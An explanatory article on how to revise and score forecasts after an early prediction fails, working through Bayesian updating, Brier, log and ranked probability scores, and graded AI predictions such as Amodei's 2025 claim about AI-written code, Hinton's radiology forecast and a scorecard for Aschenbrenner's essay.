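# Scoring and Updating Forecasts After an Early Prediction Fails

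## Forecasts, misses and the two questions a miss raises

Forecasting means stating in advance what will happen, or how likely it is. Weather services, central banks and intelligence agencies forecast routinely, and researchers have developed methods for checking how good the forecasts are. Those methods work best when there are many questions that come due soon. Much public forecasting doesn't meet those conditions. People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), for example, often make claims about both the next year and the next decade or two. Some of the near-term claims fail, and readers then have to decide what the failure means for the rest.

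Suppose a forecaster publishes two forecasts at the start of 2025, giving a technical milestone a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2030. By the end of 2026, the milestone has not happened.

A miss raises two questions. One is what the forecaster should now believe about 2030, and the other is how far other people should trust the forecaster's next number. The answers can differ, though the questions are easy to confuse because both seem to be about how wrong the forecaster was. The forecaster gave 70% to what happened, so the audience has little reason to trust them less, but the 2030 figure still has to change. If the forecaster had instead misread the data behind both numbers, trust should fall a good deal, even if the corrected 2030 figure is near 60% again.

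### What the forecaster was claiming

A point forecast is a single value, such as "the milestone will arrive in 2028". A probability forecast attaches a chance to an outcome, as both numbers in the invented case do. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts should be probabilistic because the future is uncertain, while granting that forecasters often have to give one number because of decision makers, reporting rules or habit.

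The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop from a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". In practice the distinction is less clear, because scenario writers usually choose a story they find fairly likely and may attach odds to it. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the AI 2027 scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

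Resolving a forecast means deciding, by stated criteria, what the outcome was. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and resolving it. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. Its yes-or-no questions can resolve as yes, no, ambiguous (nobody can establish what happened) or annulled (a key assumption of the question failed). Metaculus scores forecasts only on questions that resolve as yes or no.

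An event is at least as likely to happen by a later deadline as by an earlier one, and the difference can be large. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century if the years are independent.

The base rate is how often events of the relevant kind happen in a comparable set of cases, and it is the usual starting point for a forecast. It depends on which cases count as comparable. Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters in 1988 and 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. They asked only about candidates they judged plausible, and the answer over 25 years was yes for 5 of 42 questions, a base rate of 12%. The rate would have been far lower if they had included Iceland, Fiji and every other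 state. Many AI milestones have no precedent, and forecasters can reasonably disagree about whether a useful comparison set exists for such events.

### The most likely year and the median year

Behind the two numbers in the invented case there could be a full set of probabilities for the year of arrival. This one fits:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the period |
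|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| 2026 | 20% | 30% |
| 2027 | 12% | 42% |
| 2028 | 9% | 51% |
| 2029 | 5% | 56% |
| 2030 | 4% | 60% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% (2% a year) | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | – |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2026. The median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, falls in 2028. They differ because the distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of late years. Forecasts of arrival dates often have this shape, since an event cannot arrive earlier than now but can be delayed almost indefinitely. So the forecaster can consistently say, based on the table, that 2026 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably come later than 2026.

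The mean year could also serve as "the" forecast, but this table has no mean because some of the probability is on "never". Different summaries suit different readers, and some institutions publish several. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) cites the Bank of England's Inflation Report, which gave the mean, median and mode together. Problems arise when nobody specifies which summary a number is, as Gneiting shows with a simulation of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the true process and reported its mean each day had a slightly worse average absolute error than a pessimist who answered 0.05 every time. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and in that simulation it was well below the mean, so reporting the mean put the better-informed forecaster at a disadvantage.

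In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, forecast in early 2026 when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suspects that most people hear a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with new median-based figures. With a right-skewed distribution, that comparison exaggerates how far a forecaster has moved.

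One easy remedy is to publish two points on the distribution. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends this for surveys of experts, with wording such as a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The forecaster in the invented case did much the same, so we can work out what the miss implies.

### What the forecaster should now believe

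Before the miss, the 60% probability by the end of 2030 consisted of 30 percentage points on 2025–2026 and 30 on 2027–2030. The miss rules out 2025–2026, which leaves 70 points. Of those, 30 are on 2027–2030, so the new probability is 30/70, or about 43%.

It would be a mistake to stay at 60% because the deadline for the longer forecast has not passed, or to subtract the lost 30 points and say 30%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, found students making both mistakes. In one of their problems, a letter has an 80% chance of being somewhere in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and a search of the first few drawers turns up nothing. In 81 of 122 answer sheets from 61 students, the student assumed either that the chance for the whole desk never changes or that the chance for each unopened drawer never changes. None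 of the students who had to give numbers got all three right.

The two chances move in opposite directions. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. In the invented case, the chance of the milestone by 2030 has fallen from 60% to 43%, while the chance that it arrives in the four years 2027–2030 has risen from 30% to 43%. The named years in the table also move later, the mode by one year (from 2026 to 2027) and the median by five (from 2028 to 2033).

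Bayes' rule gives the same answer by a route that generalises better. In the form set out by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), it works with odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and the observation is that it has not arrived by the end of 2026.

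- The prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5.
- If the milestone does arrive by 2030, there was a 50% chance of seeing nothing by the end of 2026, because half of the 60 points lay after that date.
- If it does not arrive by 2030, seeing nothing by the end of 2026 was certain.
- The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, and the new odds are 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

This revision assumes the forecaster learned only that the date had passed. A real forecaster has also had two years of news about how close the milestone came. That news has its own likelihood ratio, which may raise the figure again or lower it further.

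### How far others should trust the forecaster

The audience is asking about a person's judgment, and good judgment with probabilities requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In the nuclear forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected, specialists and non-specialists were about equally well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage was almost entirely in distinguishing the more likely countries from the less likely ones.

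A reader cannot observe either quality directly in a single miss, since both are properties of many forecasts. But a miss can still shift the reader's belief a little, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose the reader considers two views of the forecaster in the invented case equally likely. The first is that the forecaster is calibrated, so events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The second is that the forecaster habitually expects things too soon, and such events happen only 10% of the time. A miss has a 70% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second, a likelihood ratio of about 0.78, so the reader's confidence that the forecaster is calibrated falls from 50% to 44%.

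That is a small change. A hit would have had a larger effect, with a likelihood ratio of 3 raising the reader's probability to 75%. The size of the effect depends on the probability the forecaster gave. If the forecaster had given 95%, the miss would have been much stronger evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster rarely misses at that level.

### Why long horizons make both questions harder

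Because one outcome moves belief so little, judging a forecaster takes many outcomes. Metaculus says its own scores measure a forecaster better as they accumulate over many questions and a long period. Long-range forecasters rarely build up such a record. The nuclear study is about as good as the evidence gets, and it had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues could not finish scoring the 25-year questions until 2022. Over the whole period, only three of the listed countries changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. A companion question about the use of nuclear weapons in combat will not fully resolve until 2097.

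Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for a better record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. Most had no probabilities, which matters because a forecaster who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they were 50% confident in each and badly if they were 90% confident. Few had a baseline to show whether the questions were hard. The best-run forecasting research avoids most of these faults, but largely by asking about the near future. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had horizons of one to six months.

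Near-term forecasts are therefore most of the evidence anyone has, and they may rest on different assumptions from the long-range ones. Suppose the 30% for 2026 depended on a company finishing a large computing centre on schedule, while the 60% for 2030 depended mainly on a long-running fall in the cost of computing. If the centre opened a year late, the milestone may only have been delayed to 2027, and the forecaster could reasonably keep the 2030 figure close to 60%. If computing has stopped getting cheaper, the 2030 figure should drop well below 43%. The 43% is an average over all the possible reasons for the miss, weighted by how likely each one was, so it is right only for someone who does not yet know the reason.

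A missed construction date gives the audience some evidence about how well the forecaster judges building schedules, but perhaps none about how well they understand decade-long trends. The link between the miss and the long-range forecast is even weaker when the early prediction concerned a different event, such as a test score the forecaster expected on the way to the milestone. Subtracting from the forecaster's table no longer works in that case, so somebody has to judge how much more likely the poor score was if the milestone is far off than if it is close.

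## Deciding whether a prediction has failed

In the invented case, nobody could dispute that there had been a miss. The forecast named a milestone, a date and a probability, and the date passed. Public predictions are usually looser. People make them in interviews and journalists shorten them. By the deadline the forecaster, the critics and the press may each remember a different claim. A grader who wants a verdict that both sides could accept can work in this order:

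1. Recover the original words and their date, from a transcript or recording if one exists.
2. Identify the claim, its scope (whose work, which companies, which countries), its deadline, and any probability the forecaster stated.
3. Write down what would count as true before looking at the evidence.
4. Find a grader who is neither the forecaster nor an opponent.
5. Give one of five verdicts, and date it.

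The five verdicts are:

- True: what the forecaster described happened by the deadline.
- False: it did not happen by the deadline and has not happened since.
- Late: it happened, but after the deadline.
- Partly true: the prediction had separate parts, and only some of them happened by the deadline.
- Cannot be resolved: reasonable readings of the words give different answers, or nobody can get the facts.

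On a yes-or-no question with a deadline, a late prediction is a miss, resolving as no and getting the same score as a false one. The distinction between late and false matters to someone revising a forecast or judging the forecaster's other dates. The verdict should include the date it was made, because a prediction judged false can later turn out to be late.

### What Amodei predicted

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the world was not far from a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

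The deadline is clear enough, September 2025 at the latest, but Amodei attached no probability to the claim. In the same conversation, he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident in a longer-range prediction, that within two to four years AI models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely on a computer. A grader could easily apply that number to the September 2025 claim by mistake.

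The prediction's scope is harder to determine because Amodei never said whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs, named no company, and then immediately discussed what human programmers would still have to do. This suggests he meant programming in general.

The sentence about twelve months cannot be resolved on its own. The word "may" commits the speaker to very little, so nothing about the world in March 2026 could have shown the sentence to be wrong.

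Press reports soon changed the wording of the prediction. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), published the same week, reported that Amodei predicted 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption changed "may" to "will" in his twelve-month prediction. By the following January, Fortune (2026) gave the deadline as six to nine months and the figure as "up to 90%". Under that version, the deadline was December 2025, and a much lower share might have satisfied the prediction.

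### Criteria, and who applies them

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post from an AI safety research group, contains the most careful attempt to grade the prediction. It adopts what it calls a charitable reading, in which Amodei was talking only about Anthropic. It counts code from the sort of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what they merge (accept into a shared code base). It excludes code that models produce during their own training, and probably also scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

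These exclusions can change the verdict. Redwood Research believed that AI wrote about 50% of the merged code at Anthropic, but the share was probably closer to 90% if every script that was at all useful counted. Someone who already knew both numbers could pick the rule that gave the verdict they wanted, so the rule should be set before the numbers are known.

A remark in an interview rarely comes with criteria for grading it. Redwood Research wrote its criteria seven months after the prediction, when it already had some of the evidence. A grader in that position can list the reasonable readings of the prediction and grade each one. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that even a vague forecast can be graded uncontroversially if every reasonable reading gives the same result.

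Neutral graders are also hard to find. Amodei had an obvious interest in being right. Redwood Research's author had predicted that the 90% would not happen, and so was partly an opponent, though a fairly generous one. When the deadline passed, The Information asked Claude, which Amodei's company built, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, has two AI models check verdicts blind. One is Grok, from a company that Elon Musk founded, and one of the predictions on the site is Musk's.

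It is better to name the judges when making the forecast. Open Philanthropy describes a Metaculus question about whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Because nobody can define "fairly convincing" exactly, the question named two people to settle it, and three physicists to decide by majority vote if the two disagreed. The drawback is that the forecast becomes partly a forecast of what the judges will think, but everyone knows in advance who will decide.

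### How the verdict depends on scope and deadline

Amodei's account of the prediction narrowed over time. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%", a range in which only the top figure meets the prediction. Some weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it held "on many teams", not uniformly. Redwood Research believed that such teams existed but were a minority.

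*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critical essay from late 2025, compares this defence to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of finding some sense in which a failed prediction was "essentially correct". The comparison is fair as a criticism of the word "true", because nothing in the March transcript suggests that "the code" meant the code of particular teams at one company. But the essay also describes the outcome as nothing close to the prediction. That is too harsh on the narrower, company-wide reading, since half of Anthropic's merged code is far above the low single digits of early 2025.

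Outside Anthropic, AI wrote a much smaller share of code. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated for The Information that AI was generating about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, though Fortune gave a similar range of 20–40% for most other businesses in January 2026. Fortune still called the prediction "largely true" of Anthropic itself because Claude had written almost all of one product. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported the same month that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had AI write all of his code. AI can write all the code for one product or one engineer well before it writes 90% of the company's code.

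The company figure eventually passed 90%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed in October, put Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%. The prospectus is a better source than a remark on stage, and close to what Redwood Research had asked for, which was an official figure with an explanation of how Anthropic measured it. The explanation is still missing, and Montoro notes that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution.

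| What "the code" covers | AI's share in autumn 2025 | AI's share later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% on a minority of teams (Redwood Research) | – | True |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% (Redwood Research) | Over 90% of contributions in September 2026 (Montoro) | Late |
| Code in general | About 40% of all code, 20–25% in production (The Information) | 20–40% at most other businesses in January 2026 (Fortune) | False on the figures to January 2026 |

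The first row is not a reasonable reading of what Amodei said. Under the other two readings, the prediction had failed when its deadline passed, so it can't be graded "true". The choice between "late" and "false" depends on which code the prediction covers. The transcript better supports code in general, which makes the grade "false", at least until someone produces a more recent industry-wide figure of 90%. A grader who accepts Redwood Research's charitable reading should choose "late".

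Both readings use the share of code written by AI because that was what Amodei predicted, but that share is a poor measure of the effect on jobs, which his audience was asking about. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a second figure from the prospectus: the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A tenth of that volume is still more than 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024, so AI could write 90% of the code while people also wrote more than before. Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double when AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Whether the prediction is late or true may therefore show little about Amodei's views on employment.

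### What "late" adds to "false"

Scoring a prediction as false doesn't settle whether the forecaster was wrong about the speed or about the whole idea. In October 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have argued that the share of code written by AI at Anthropic would level off at 60% or 70%, since some code might be too delicate to hand over. A year later that argument no longer held for Anthropic. Amodei had been right about where the share was heading, but it took longer than he predicted.

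It also helps to measure how late a prediction was. If Anthropic's figures for May and September 2026 measure the same thing, the share passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction. Amodei had said three to six months. Redwood Research's October 2025 estimate, 9 to 15 months after the prediction, was much closer but may also have been slightly early.

The number is less informative than it looks because the error could be a fixed delay or a multiple of the predicted time. Amodei's longer-range prediction, of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners, was for 2027–2029. Adding a year moves that to 2028–2030. If everything takes three times as long as he expects, it moves to 2031–2037. One late result isn't enough to determine which adjustment is right, and that result concerned a different event.

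Calling a prediction "late" can become a way of never being wrong, since almost any prediction of progress may come true eventually. The remedy is to state the delay next to the original horizon. A one-year delay is a serious error for a six-month prediction but a very good result for a twenty-year one. Repeated predictions also need separate verdicts. According to the same critical essay, Musk had predicted every year for about seven years that Tesla's cars would have roughly full autonomy within about a year. If Tesla gets there, the last prediction may prove true, but the earlier ones will still have been late.

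### One closed case and one open scorecard

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The deadline passed in 2021. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, citing a 17.3% rise in the number of US radiologists, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

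The deadline passed long ago, so more time cannot make the prediction come true as stated. The ledger's criterion is open to question, though, because Hinton's claim was about performance and the criterion is whether AI had displaced radiologists, through falling demand or headcount. Software could read scans better than people do while hospitals kept hiring, for instance because demand for scans was growing or radiologists also do other work. Training also takes years, so even a complete halt in 2016 would hardly have shown in the headcount by 2021. The figures count strongly against Hinton's advice, which would have made a shortage worse. To grade the claim about performance, someone would have to decide which tasks to include, then compare software with radiologists as of 2021. The ledger's quotation also comes from a 2022 university publication, so a careful grader would check the 2016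 recording for anything Hinton said next.

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is a harder case because most of its deadlines are still ahead. It argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. A scorecard that one reader published at the two-year mark, in mid-2026, graded eight of its predictions:

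| Grade | Number | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 3 | AI models outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025/26; computing power and algorithms keep improving at the stated rates; investment accelerates towards a trillion-dollar scale |
| Wrong | 1 | Open-source AI fades, leaving the US with a lasting lead from proprietary algorithms |
| Open | 2 | AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027; the US government launches a formal project by 2027/28 |
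| Too early | 2 | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

Only "wrong" is a verdict in the sense used here. "Open" and "too early" mean there is nothing to grade yet, and "on track" is the grader's forecast of a future verdict. The scorecard therefore has one miss and three predictions without a verdict, so counting those three as hits would be a mistake.

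The scorecard's best feature is that its author stated in advance what evidence would change each grade. The author graded the prediction about open-source AI "wrong" because Chinese models that anyone could download were only about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The grade would revert to "open" if that gap grew past roughly 18 months for two model generations in a row. Readers can therefore dispute the 18-month threshold now, before they know which side it will favour.

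The author also graded each prediction by what a careful reader would have understood in 2024, rather than by the meaning easiest to defend in hindsight. This choice led to the only "wrong" grade. On a narrower reading, Aschenbrenner claimed only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which was still true. One commenter therefore thought the prediction had not clearly failed, and the author conceded that whether open-source AI fades and whether proprietary developers keep a lasting advantage are separate questions. Because the prediction had these two parts, "partly true" might have been a better grade.

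### Forecasts that nobody can resolve

Amodei, Hinton and Aschenbrenner at least made their predictions recently enough for people to remember the context. The forecasts in Open Philanthropy's review were decades old, and its examples show that some are very hard to grade.

A 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 needs no interpretation.

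Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to score if nobody collected the data needed to check it. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Open Philanthropy to grade old forecasts found two sources for the actual figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers found figures only for other years, so they had to estimate the number for 2000.

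The same researchers showed how a scoring rule can go wrong when it ignores what kind of claim the forecaster made. They treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 document described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations did have those antennas in 1985, but they had been in place since 1972, so the researchers scored the forecast as incorrect, with an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990 also failed. The true figure that year was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the rate had reached 55% in 1985 and the researchers scored only the date.

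When the old forecasts gave a degree of confidence, they usually used words like "possibly" and "likely", which different people take to mean very different things. Open Philanthropy repeats a story that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a planned landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy apparently took them as much more encouraging. The landing failed, which would be a bad miss for a forecaster who had given it a 75% chance of success but the expected result for one who had given it 25%.

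## Scoring a single probability forecast

Once a grader has settled what happened, they can give a numerical score to a forecast that stated a probability. Amodei's prediction about code had no probability, so a grader can call it late or false but cannot score it. The forecaster in the invented case, here called A, gave the milestone a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2026. A second invented forecaster, B, is more sceptical and gave the same event 5%.

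The choice of score matters because forecasters respond to it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system", forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. The remedy he proposed is now the most familiar score. For a yes-or-no event, its modern form is

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.

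The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. Some papers reverse the sign so that lower is better, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Brier, A (30%) | Brier, B (5%) | Log, A (30%) | Log, B (5%) |
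|---|---|---|---|---|
| No milestone | 0.09 | 0.0025 | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| Milestone | 0.49 | 0.9025 | −1.20 | −3.00 |

The milestone did not arrive in the invented case, so B has the better score under both rules.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect a better score by stating a probability they do not believe. It is strictly proper if every dishonest statement has a worse expected score than the honest one. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The forecaster expects a score of (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

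q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the stated forecast p. The term (p − q)² is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by stating q.

The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The expected score is therefore highest when p equals q.

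If q is now the true chance, each forecaster's expected Brier score depends on the squared distance between the stated probability and q, so the forecaster closer to q has the better expected score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) derives the squared-distance result more generally. Halfway between 5% and 30% is 17.5%, so B has the better expected score only if the true chance was below 17.5%.

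Under the log score, A and B break even when the true chance is about 14.6%. If the true chance was 16%, B gets the better Brier score on average and A gets the better log score, although both rules are strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

The proof assumes that forecasters want the best average score. Proper rules guarantee honesty only from risk-neutral people, according to Lehmann (2025) in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to score forecasts when nobody can check the outcome. A public forecaster who gains more fame from one spectacular success than they lose from several failures may still exaggerate.

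### Counting hits and rewarding confidence

Perhaps the most natural way to judge forecasters is to count how often the outcome they thought more likely happened. A, B and someone who had said 49% would all tie with one hit each. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but someone who believes 30% can say 1% and expect the same score.

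A forecast shouldn't get credit just for including the right answer, because it can still score worse than no forecast at all. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests AI agents on forecasting, illustrates this with a hypothetical forecast of the 2026 Super Bowl that gave 15% to the Seattle Seahawks, who won, and 55% to the Chiefs. The squared errors on those two teams are 0.7225 and 0.3025, which add up to 1.025 before counting smaller errors on two other teams. A forecaster who put no probability on any team would have had a lower total squared error of 1.

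Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened is even worse, because it directly rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and states a probability of p expects a score of 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 − 0.4p. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.58, while a forecast of 0% has one of 0.70. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a fair die. If the question is whether the next roll will be a six, an honest forecast of 17% averages 0.72 and an exaggerated forecast of 5% averages 0.80.

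Average error in percentage points creates the same incentive to exaggerate, because on a yes-or-no question the error is one minus this score. Squaring the error, as the Brier score does, removes that incentive.

### How the two rules treat confident errors

If the milestone had arrived, B's 5% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.90. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, which is only slightly worse. Under the log score, the 5% forecast would have scored −3.0 and the 0.1% forecast −6.9. A forecast of 0% would have scored minus infinity, which no number of later successes could offset. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. The site accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which keeps the penalties finite.

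*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that the log score has no lower limit and is highly sensitive to small changes in the forecast. The objection has some merit when a forecaster enters 0% but means "very unlikely". But a 1% risk is ten times as large as a 0.1% risk, and anyone deciding whether to insure against a disaster needs forecasters to distinguish the two.

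The choice between the Brier score and the log score can depend on the decisions people will make with the forecast. Each user might act once the probability passes some threshold, which can differ from user to user. In the theory that Gneiting and Raftery review, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). The log score therefore gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%.

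The Brier score suits questions where moderate probabilities matter most, or where one blunder should not dominate the record. The log score suits rare events with serious consequences. Metaculus says it uses log scores for this reason, since it wants to forecast events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score.

The log score also fits Bayes' rule, because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. B gave the milestone's absence a probability of 0.95 and A gave it 0.70, so the ratio is 1.36 in B's favor. A reader who had thought A and B equally likely to have the right probability should now be 58% confident that B has it. If the milestone had arrived, the ratio would have been 6 in A's favor, and the reader should have been 86% confident that A had it.

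### Scoring a forecast of a date

The forecasters' numbers for 2026 are only part of what they believe about the milestone. For a full set of probabilities over dates, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by date x, and H(x) is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from the event onwards. In effect, the grader computes a Brier score for whether the event has happened by each possible date, then adds up the scores. Lower totals are better. The total is in units of time, and if the forecaster named a single date with certainty, it equals the size of their error. For example, a forecaster who was certain of 2028 would score 3 years if the event happened in 2031.

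When probabilities are given year by year, a sum replaces the integral, as in the ranked probability score formula in *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022). The sum needs a last year because A put some probability on "never". If the milestone arrived, the squared gap would stay above zero in every later year, and the total would grow without limit.

Suppose that B also published a probability for each year, that scoring runs to the end of 2030, and that the milestone arrives in 2029:

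| By the end of | A's probability | B's probability | Has it happened? | A's squared gap | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 2% | No | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |
| 2026 | 30% | 5% | No | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| 2027 | 42% | 10% | No | 0.1764 | 0.0100 |
| 2028 | 51% | 16% | No | 0.2601 | 0.0256 |
| 2029 | 56% | 23% | Yes | 0.1936 | 0.5929 |
| 2030 | 60% | 30% | Yes | 0.1600 | 0.4900 |
| Total | | | | 0.89 | 1.12 |

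A wins after trailing for years, but B wins on the log score, which depends only on the probability given to 2029. A gave that year 5% and B gave it 7%, so their log scores are −3.00 and −2.66.

The two rules score near misses differently. The ranked score penalizes probability far from the true outcome more than probability next to it, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains. A's median year was 2028, so A scores well under this rule when the milestone arrives in 2029, even though A thought that particular year unlikely. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects to this feature and recommends always reporting the log score. Gneiting and Raftery are more sympathetic to the ranked score, noting that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that take distance into account. Metaculus surveyed its users, who were fairly evenly split,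 and kept the log score.

The ranked score is usually more useful for arrival dates, because people planning around a milestone care whether a forecast was off by one year or ten. But the result can depend on the last year scored, so the grader should choose that year before anyone knows the outcome. In this case, B would still have been ahead, 0.63 to 0.73, if scoring had stopped at the end of 2029.

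### Scoring before the event has happened

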